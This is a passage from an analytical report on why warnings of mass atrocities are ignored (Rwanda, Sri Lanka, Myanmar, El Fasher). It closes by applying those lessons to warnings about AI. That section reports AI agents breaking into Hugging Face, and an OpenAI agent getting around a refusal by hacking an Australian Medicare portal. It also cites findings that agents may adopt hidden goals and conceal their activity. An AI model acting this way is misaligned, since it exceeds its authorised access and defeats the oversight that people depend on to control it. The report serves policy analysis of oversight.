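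Jentleson's main conclusion was that force, or the threat of it, is rarely enough to prevent a conflict but is often necessary. In one study he cited, negotiations had ended only 29 per cent of civil wars, compared with 55 per cent of wars between states. This is a good argument about wars already under way but a weaker one about disputes that have not yet become wars. The mediators in Kenya and Congo succeeded without threatening military action.

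Jentleson's comparison of Macedonia with East Timor is more useful. In 1999 Indonesia agreed to let the East Timorese vote on independence, and militias backed by its army began killing people months before the ballot. Jentleson thought a UN force there would probably have prevented the worst of the violence that followed the vote. Macedonia had asked for troops, but the UN would have had to press Indonesia to accept them and chose not to.

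### What makes a warning persuasive

While Jentleson and his contributors mostly asked what governments did, Meyer, De Franco and Otto (2019) asked in *Warning about War* why officials believed some warnings and dismissed others. They studied Rwanda in 1994, Darfur in 2003, Georgia in 2008 and Ukraine in 2014, and compared how the United States, Britain, Germany, the UN, the European Union and the OSCE treated warnings. They traced warnings from diplomats, intelligence analysts, journalists and charities, and interviewed people who had given or received them.

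Meyer and colleagues counted persuasion as a matter of degree, in which a warning can get officials to pay more attention, change their minds, or mobilise for action.

According to the book's final chapter, *When Are Warnings Heeded and What Can Warners Do?* (2019), earlier researchers counted too many warnings, because most analysis of foreign countries was not presented as a warning, or it hedged the alarming part or buried it in routine reporting. Dallaire's cable fits this description, since the alleged plan to exterminate the Tutsi appeared in its sixth paragraph.

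The chapter names six factors that did most to decide whether a warning persuaded anyone:

- how hard the particular conflict was to diagnose
- how much was politically at stake for the government in that country
- the ability and credibility of the officials giving the warning
- whether a small group of highly credible outsiders, such as leading journalists and human rights organisations, took up the case
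- how many other problems were competing for attention
- the policy that the government already favoured

Only two of the six factors concern the people who give warnings. Those people could also influence a third, competition for attention, by choosing when to warn. The stakes, existing policy and the difficulty of the case are mostly beyond their control. Meyer and his co-authors set out to challenge explanations that blame decision-makers, but their list still attributes much of the influence to the decision-maker's situation.

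A clear warning can be useful even if it fails to persuade. Meyer said in King's College London's *When and why are warnings about violent conflict heeded?* (2019) that decision-makers who reject a claim from a trustworthy source can later be held accountable for doing so. An official can hardly be blamed for missing a warning that was only a sentence in a weekly report.

Darfur shows that a warning can persuade a government without protecting the people at risk. Andrew Natsios, head of the US government's aid agency, pressed the issue within the administration in 2004. That September, Secretary of State Colin Powell told Congress that genocide had taken place in Darfur. By then the worst wave of killing had passed, and a large UN-led force did not take over until the end of 2007.

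### Sri Lanka and Myanmar

In Sri Lanka, UN staff had information about civilian deaths and held much of it back. They withdrew from the war zone in September 2008, when the government said it could not guarantee their safety. Staff in the capital set up a system for checking reports of civilian deaths. By early March 2009 they had counted more than 2,800 since January, but senior officials did not want to publish the figure. Navi Pillay, the UN human rights chief, used it in a public statement anyway. The war ended in May, and a UN panel of experts later found credible reports of up to 40,000 civilian deaths.

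Ban Ki-moon asked Charles Petrie, a former UN official, to lead an internal review, and published it in November 2012. Petrie's panel found a systemic failure. Officials had worried that speaking out would cost them access to people who needed aid, and headquarters had told governments what it thought they wanted to hear. The inquiry into Rwanda had described much the same habit 13 years earlier.

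The panel could not show that franker briefings would have changed the outcome. The Sri Lankan government was about to win a 26-year war against the Tamil Tigers, a group that many governments considered terrorists and that was itself shooting civilians who tried to escape. A week after the war ended, when its members already knew about the deaths, the UN Human Rights Council voted 29 to 12 to commend the government's help for displaced people.

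Petrie's report led to Human Rights up Front, a reform meant to make the whole UN treat serious abuses as an early warning. Myanmar was its first severe test. UN investigators reported in February 2017 that the security forces had probably committed crimes against humanity against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, during an operation the previous autumn. That August, after Rohingya militants attacked police posts, the army began a much larger operation, and more than 700,000 people fled to Bangladesh.

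Gert Rosenthal, a former foreign minister of Guatemala, reviewed the UN's conduct and reported in 2019 that some officials had favoured quiet diplomacy with the government and others public criticism, and that nobody at headquarters had settled the dispute. Like Petrie, he called the failures systemic, and he named no one responsible. He also blamed the Security Council for giving the Secretariat too little support. The Council had issued only a statement because China opposed a resolution.

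These reviews are better evidence about the Secretariat than about governments. Both men had access to UN staff and files, but neither could find out why ministers in Beijing, Delhi or Washington had made their choices.

### El Fasher

In spring 2024, the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group at war with the Sudanese army, surrounded El Fasher, the last big city in Darfur that the army still held. The year before, the RSF and allied militias had killed thousands of people, mostly from the Masalit ethnic group, in El Geneina, another city in Darfur. People warning about El Fasher could therefore name the place, the likely killers and the likely victims.

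In April 2024 senior UN officials warned the Security Council about an attack on El Fasher, in Sudan, and the American ambassador said publicly that the city was on the brink of a large-scale massacre. On 13 June the Council demanded, by 14 votes to none with Russia abstaining, that the Rapid Support Forces (RSF) end their siege of the city, but it provided no means of enforcing the demand. In September a UN fact-finding mission called for an independent force to protect civilians, and Sudan's government rejected the proposal. Secretary-General António Guterres told the Council in October that the conditions for such a force did not exist. In November Russia vetoed a draft resolution on protecting civilians.

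The warnings became more specific in 2025. In April the RSF overran Zamzam, a large camp for displaced people just outside El Fasher, and killed hundreds. By August researchers at Yale University could see from satellite images that the RSF was building an earth wall around the city, which would trap anyone trying to leave. On 2 October Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, warned of large-scale, ethnically driven atrocities. The RSF took the army's headquarters on 26 October, and its fighters killed civilians in the streets, on the roads out and in a maternity hospital. Four days later the Security Council condemned the killings.

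The officials who read the January cable could say they had only one doubtful informant, but governments in this case had 18 months of warning, several independent sources and a recent massacre by the same group. The main uncertainty was what would work. An outside force would have needed to fight its way into a besieged city against the wishes of both sides. But governments could have put much more pressure on the RSF's foreign suppliers. UN experts found it credible that the United Arab Emirates was sending the RSF weapons, though the Emirates denied it.

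### Testing "political will"

As with Rwanda, the claim that the world had the political will to act in Macedonia but lacked it in El Fasher needs evidence besides the inaction itself.

On 19 April 1994 President Clinton reported to Congress that about 200 more soldiers had joined the American contingent in Macedonia. Two days later his government voted to cut UNAMIR to 270 people. Even after Somalia, the United States was willing to run a small risk in a quiet country near its European allies, but not to support a dangerous mission in central Africa. Interests and risk both differed between the two cases, so the comparison cannot separate their effects.

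Leaders often blame inaction on a public that will not accept casualties, and opinion polls help test that claim. Jentleson reports that just after American soldiers died in Mogadishu, 90 per cent of Americans agreed that the United States could not solve Somalia's political problems and should bring the troops home. Six months later, 56 per cent favoured finding some way to help in Rwanda, though they were still reluctant to send soldiers. Congress often criticised the use of force in the 1990s but rarely prohibited it. Clinton would probably have faced opposition to a combat mission in Rwanda, but these polls do not explain why his officials argued against keeping other countries' peacekeepers there.

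Votes at the UN are weaker evidence of action than troops, money or pressure on allies, because a government can vote without giving anything up. Fourteen governments voted to demand an end to the siege of El Fasher, but when the city fell, donors had provided little more than a quarter of the money the UN had requested for Sudan.

| Case | Did the government concerned accept outside help? | What other governments contributed |
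|---|---|---|
| Macedonia, 1992 | It asked for a force | Canadian, Nordic and American troops |
| Kenya, 2008 | It accepted mediators | Senior diplomats and threats to withhold visas |
| Rwanda, early 1994 | It accepted UNAMIR | A poorly equipped force, and no support for a stronger mandate |
| Sri Lanka, 2009 | No | Private appeals and humanitarian aid |
| Myanmar, 2017 | No | Aid for refugees and sanctions on a few officers |
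| El Fasher, 2024–25 | It rejected a protection force | Sanctions, mediation and an underfunded aid appeal |

Outside governments acted effectively in Macedonia and Kenya, where the response required little of them and the host government accepted it. Rwanda's government had also consented to peacekeepers, but protecting people there would have meant fighting. The clarity of the warning seems to have mattered less, since the warnings about El Fasher were far more precise than those about Macedonia but did not lead to effective action.

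This pattern rests on very few cases. Jentleson's ten, the four in *Warning about War* and the later ones in this section total 17 without duplicates, and the researchers chose most of them because they were famous or instructive. Six factors, each present or absent, can combine in 64 ways. It helps that Meyer and his co-authors could compare many warnings and six recipients within their four conflicts, but four conflicts are still too few to show which factor matters most.

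The cases also influenced one another. The deaths in Somalia made governments more cautious about Rwanda, and the failures in Rwanda and Bosnia were on Annan's mind when he went to Kenya. Any such list will also miss warnings that led an ambassador to make a few telephone calls, after which no conflict broke out.

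## What do these failures suggest for warnings about AI sent to international bodies?

Company executives and independent scientists now warn international bodies that AI could escape human control or help terrorists make biological weapons. Neither disaster has happened, so nobody can yet tell which warnings are sound. What happened to the warnings about Rwanda and Srebrenica can still suggest where the warnings about AI are likely to stall.

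### Where warnings about AI go

No organisation is responsible for receiving warnings about AI from everybody. Governments have created several partial channels since 2023, and the Security Council has also discussed the subject.

| Channel | Who may warn | Who receives the warning | What the recipient must or can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | The experts who write it | Governments and the public | No duty to respond |
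| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | The panel's 40 members | The General Assembly and the yearly Dialogue | Discuss the findings |
| Network of national AI safety institutes | Member institutes | Other members | Compare methods and run joint tests |
| Incident reports under the EU's AI Act | Developers of the most capable models, who must report serious incidents | The European Commission | Can demand information, restrict or recall a model, and impose fines |
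| US–China incident channel | The two governments | Each other | Undefined when they announced it |
| Security Council | Its members, the Secretary-General and invited speakers | The fifteen members | Must meet if the Secretary-General invokes Article 99, and can bind states unless a permanent member vetoes |

The International AI Safety Report grew out of a summit Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it. About 30 governments nominate advisers, and companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI comment on drafts. The writers summarise the evidence and leave policy to governments.

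Bengio also co-chairs the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the panel assesses existing research and issues a "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report once a year. Its members may add shorter briefs when they see a need. They cannot demand a company's records, and military AI is outside their remit.

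The panel has already used a brief to issue a warning. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. About two months later, the panel published an assessment. According to the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel found that stopping this incident did not guarantee that people could control more capable agents, but it did not predict a severe loss of control. The UN does not review or approve the panel's findings, so no government could have softened the text.

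The panel presents its annual report at the Global Dialogue, a meeting of up to two days. Its two co-chairs then write a summary, which governments are not required to act on. The first Dialogue, in Geneva in July 2026, drew delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The main themes were unequal access to AI, human rights, the protection of children and international cooperation. The next session is in May 2027.

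Some governments oppose even a limited UN role on AI. In November 2026 a UN committee approved a draft affirming the organisation's role in bringing countries together to discuss AI, by 79 votes to 57 with 47 abstentions. The United States and the European Union objected, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026).

National AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced models. Ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Australia and the EU, formed a network in November 2024 to compare methods and run joint tests. China is not a member. An institute that finds something alarming can tell the others, but membership doesn't require it to, and the others have no authority over a foreign company.

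The European Commission has much stronger powers. Under the AI Act, companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk" must report serious incidents to it without undue delay. A panel of experts can also send it a formal alert about a dangerous model, and employees can use a whistleblowing tool. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that break these rules. A code of practice that OpenAI and Anthropic have signed gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. But the Act ties a serious incident to consequences such as a death or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, so a company could reasonably conclude that a near miss does not count.

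The United States and China announced their channel after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official statements, which are almost identical except that the White House wrote "SI", short for "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers to "AI". The two governments also agreed to hold talks on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November.

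Neither the United States nor China had explained what counted as an incident, how their hotline would work or which agencies would use it, according to VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng*, which relays a report by the Russian broadcaster RT. Trump said that he and Xi had spent little time on AI, and most of that on the name. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that Washington and Beijing need to get into the habit of talking before they have to use the hotline in an emergency.

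### What the Security Council heard

The Council first met formally on AI in July 2023, under a British presidency, and again in December 2024, under an American one, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). On 23 September 2026 it heard from Bengio and company leaders Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face.

Bengio, Altman and Amodei also proposed ways to respond to the dangers they described. Bengio asked for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way of reporting one. Altman wanted rapid systems for reporting and classifying incidents, and secure channels for reporting new vulnerabilities, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Amodei proposed a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, common standards for testing models,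 and international reporting of serious safety incidents.

Britain and France supported more international regulation. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). He also accused "certain major Powers" of seeking "digital hegemony", according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*.

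Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the Council that the United States supported dialogue but would reject new global governance structures. MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council* quotes him as saying that "a global regulator" would not secure a prosperous future. He said his government was instead testing new models with the leading companies, among other measures. The United States can veto any resolution, so his statement largely determined how far the Council could go.

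### OpenAI's notice to Australia

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website, and OpenAI told the government in September. OpenAI was reporting a past event rather than forecasting one, but the Australian government later tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament, so outsiders can trace how officials passed the message along.

The internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards, was researching medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the agent first failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. It then broke into a portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, the national health insurance system. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached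 patients' records.

The breach happened on 18 June, or 19 June in Australia. The table uses Australian dates.

| Stage | Time taken |
|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record of it | Up to 54 days |
| From that record to OpenAI's email to the Australian agency | At least 29 days |
| From the email to the agency's first look at it | About 36 hours |
| From that first look to taking the portal offline | Just over 4 days |
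| From the email to the prime minister's office | 9 days |

Most of the delay was at OpenAI. The company found the breach only because the Hugging Face attack led it to review billions of old training and evaluation runs. It then waited a month to tell anybody. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and had since learned that it was better to pass on partial information. He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email.

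The email went to a public inbox for cybersecurity tip-offs at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. Kwon said staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and so wrote to technical contacts rather than ministers, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

The agency also treated it as a technical matter. Its security staff confirmed the vulnerability, rated the impact "low", told Australia's signals intelligence agency and shut the portal. On 19 September an aide to the responsible minister asked whether anyone had contacted Australia's AI Safety Institute, "as we will get asked when they were advised", but nobody had.

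The "low" rating was reasonable for the damage done. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, later called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. But the rating was misleading about the incident's significance, because an AI agent had got around a refusal by breaking into a government's computer. Dallaire's January cable had made the wider danger just as easy to miss, because its heading presented it as a request to protect an informant.

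Services Australia's security chief also said he would ask OpenAI to agree that neither side would publish anything about the breach without the other's consent. By then the portal had been offline for three days, so there was less reason for secrecy to keep attackers from using the vulnerability. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach the following week in New York, where Altman had come to ask the Security Council for rapid incident reporting.

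None of the six international channels would reliably have brought the news to Australia sooner. The EU's reports go to the Commission, and an incident that harmed nobody and involved an unreleased model might not have required one. The US–China channel did not exist. Australia belongs to the network of safety institutes, but its own institute did not know about the incident. Under a five-day deadline like the one in the European code, counted from 12 August, the email would have been due by 17 August, more than three weeks before it was sent.

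OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. It said it had alerted the New South Wales government to another breach within 48 hours. Kwon apologised and supported mandatory reporting, which the Australian government is considering (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, 2026).

### Evidence and credibility

Qinghua Lu, an engineer on the UN panel, compares AI with aviation, medicine and cybersecurity, where people learned to manage danger through incident reports and independent scrutiny. The comparison below with Rwanda and Srebrenica is this report's inference from those two cases, not a finding of the panel.

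The evidence about AI resembles what Dallaire had in January 1994. His informant made some claims that peacekeepers could check, such as where the militia kept its rifles, and a much graver one that was his own guess, that Tutsi were being registered so they could be killed. The break-ins at Hugging Face and in Australia are likewise documented, but the claim that more capable agents will one day escape control altogether is an extrapolation. A cautious official can accept that the break-ins happened without accepting that claim.

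People who forecast genocide can test their models on several dozen past cases. There has been no AI catastrophe, so people who forecast one have no past cases to test against, no base rate, and no way to work out how many such warnings prove right.

Researchers with funding from Britain's AI Security Institute recorded more than 300 smaller incidents in July 2026 in which AI systems escaped users' control, lied, ignored instructions or acted harmfully, nearly double the June figure. The number comes from the OECD incident monitor's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), a machine-written summary of a news report. More incidents may have happened in July, or more people may have been looking for them after the Hugging Face attack, as OpenAI was. Either way, nobody knows how many small incidents to expect for each large one.

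The credibility of the people giving the warning is a bigger difference. Dallaire did not arm the militia he reported on, but Altman and Amodei run companies that build the systems they describe as dangerous, so listeners can suspect their motives. A warning that a product may be powerful enough to threaten humanity also advertises the product, and strict rules may be easier for large companies to bear than for small rivals. But companies know things about their models that outsiders do not. OpenAI's admissions about Australia damaged its reputation there, so advertising cannot explain them.

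The closest counterpart in Rwanda to AI companies that warn about their own technology is probably the informant Jean-Pierre Turatsinze. Like them, he was part of what he was reporting, had something to gain, and knew things outsiders could not. UN officials had good reason to doubt him, but they could have checked more of his story. The companies' warnings can be doubted and checked in the same way. If independent testers can examine OpenAI's models and records, officials do not have to decide whether Sam Altman is sincere.

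Meyer, De Franco and Otto found that warnings about war were more persuasive when credible outsiders supported them. The UN panel could do this for warnings about AI, since its members serve in a personal capacity and had to disclose conflicts of interest. But it can only assess existing research, so it would have nothing to assess if a company did not publish what its agents did.

### Routes and powers

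Most warnings about AI are public, unlike many of those about Rwanda. The UN Commission on Human Rights took about half a year to consider Ndiaye's report on the Rwandan massacres, whereas Bengio spoke to the Security Council two days after his panel published its brief. The first discovery inside a company is still private, and in the Australian case the longest delay came at that stage.

The channels for warnings about AI are weaker in the power they give recipients to act. In January 1994, Riza and Dallaire argued over whether UNAMIR's mandate allowed it to seize weapons. Members of the UN panel and the network of safety institutes have no comparable powers, even disputed ones. Outside the EU, officials who received a well-founded warning would have to improvise a response or ask for another report.

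After the panel's brief, António Guterres supported a different arrangement. On 21 September, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. In a statement quoted in dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*, Guterres noted a call for governments to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification, and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

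The last of those functions is close to what George and Holl's work suggests. If governments agree in advance which test result will trigger a meeting, nobody has to persuade them to hold one. Like Article 99, this would secure a meeting but wouldn't guarantee a decision.

### Cost, and who can refuse

The clearest similarity to 1994 is that the requested response is expensive. Slowing AI development could cost companies and their governments large sums and might lose them a lead over rivals. As in Macedonia and Kenya, governments have agreed more readily to cheap, unintrusive measures, such as a telephone line, than to testing rules that could delay a company's product.

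The United States and China can both refuse to act on a warning about AI, and both have a stronger reason to refuse than the permanent members had in 1994. American officials then did not want to pay to protect foreigners in a country where the United States had few interests. The leading AI companies are mostly American and Chinese, so these two governments are in something like the position of the host country. Rwanda's government consented to peacekeepers, but Trump told the General Assembly that he rejected "any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI and that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot", according to The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*.

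Warnings about AI differ from the warnings about Rwanda in who is in danger. Hardly any of the officials who read warnings about Rwanda risked their own lives, or their fellow citizens' lives, by ignoring them. An American or Chinese leader who ignores a correct warning about AI may be among the victims. This should make them more receptive, because they have no reason to discount the harm as something that happens to foreigners. An AI warning is in this way more like the warnings of surprise attack that Wohlstetter and Betts studied. But personal danger does not guarantee belief. Stalin dismissed warnings of the German invasion in 1941, partly because he feared, as leaders warned about AI may, that taking precautions would leave him worse off.

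Suppose an AI disaster would do 10,000 units of harm and slowing development would do 10. If slowing down would prevent the disaster half the time, the earlier arithmetic implies that a government should do it once it thinks the disaster is more than 0.2 per cent likely. If one country slows down alone while its rivals carry on, the measure may work only one time in a hundred, and the threshold rises to 10 per cent. The figures are invented, but they show why a sceptical government might want agreement with its rivals more than a better forecast. They also show a weakness in the argument for acting, since anyone can justify almost any measure by assuming a large enough disaster.

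An AI company can also act on its own warning more easily than Dallaire could. He could not give himself more troops or a stronger mandate, but a company that sees a danger in its own model can stop the work. Amodei told the Council that Anthropic would "slow down as much as necessary" to make each system safe, but that the problem was bigger than any one company. Bengio told members not to accept the companies' claim that they were trapped in a race, because the race was "the product of choices". Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control* reported both speeches.

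Both men have a point. If one company holds back, a less careful one might take the lead. But governments will find it easier to dismiss a warning if the person giving it carries on with the work, just as the Bosnian Serbs could dismiss the threat of air strikes when UN officials kept saying they did not want to use them.

### Would a visible accident create the will to act?

People who worry about AI sometimes hope for a "warning shot", an accident serious enough to frighten governments but small enough to recover from. If one happens and leads governments to act, failing to persuade them now matters less.

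Nuclear history gives them some support. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 led Washington and Moscow to agree on a direct communications line eight months later. In April 1986 the Soviet Union said nothing publicly about the explosion at Chernobyl until Swedish instruments detected the radiation. That September governments adopted a convention requiring states to notify other countries of nuclear accidents that could affect them.

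In Bosnia, Western governments that had refused for two years to use serious force did so within weeks of the Srebrenica massacre. After the town fell, they threatened to use substantial air power if the Serbs attacked Goražde, another safe area. NATO began a bombing campaign at the end of August 1995, after a mortar attack on a market in Sarajevo. The bombing, along with Croatian and Bosnian ground offensives, helped end the war that autumn.

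The events of 2026 seem to fit this pattern. Within about two months of the Hugging Face attack, the UN panel had published its brief, 22 countries had signed a declaration, and the United States and China had agreed on an incident channel. It is hard to say how much of this the attack caused. The Council had met on AI in earlier years without such an accident, and leaders come to New York every September anyway.

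Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in a 2022 essay that warning shots probably would not change much. He pointed to covid-19, after which governments did little to prevent the next pandemic. The massacres in Burundi in 1993 likewise drew little international reaction. Governments can also draw the wrong lesson from an accident, as they did from the deaths of peacekeepers in Somalia.

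People can also read the same accident in different ways. The UN panel concluded from the Hugging Face attack that OpenAI had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices and, more seriously in its view, that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal what they do. Improving cybersecurity is easier than changing how companies train their models, so an official who would rather not confront the second problem can deal with the first and feel that he has responded.

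Frequent small accidents may also start to seem routine, as massacres did in Rwanda before 1994. If researchers record hundreds of AI incidents a month, the next one may attract less notice than the break-in at Hugging Face did, even if it is more serious.

Finally, a warning shot is useful only if governments notice it, and Australia did not notice the break-in at its own portal. The panel expects agents to get better at hiding their activity, so governments may see fewer signs of the danger as it grows. In its preliminary report of July 2026, the panel acknowledged more generally that policymakers who wait for clear evidence may find that they have waited too long (United Nations, 2026). Guterres advised governments that month, "do not wait" (UN News, 2026).

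An accident would probably lead governments to agree on modest measures such as reporting rules and hotlines, but might not lead them to agree on slowing development. The Hugging Face attack has had roughly that effect so far. A much worse accident could do more, as Srebrenica did, but an AI accident that killed thousands of people might not stop there.

How much governments achieve after an accident may depend on what they prepared before it. They could write the 1986 convention in five months partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency had published guidelines in 1985 on which radiation releases a state should report. When the United States and China announced their channel for AI incidents, they had not yet defined an incident.
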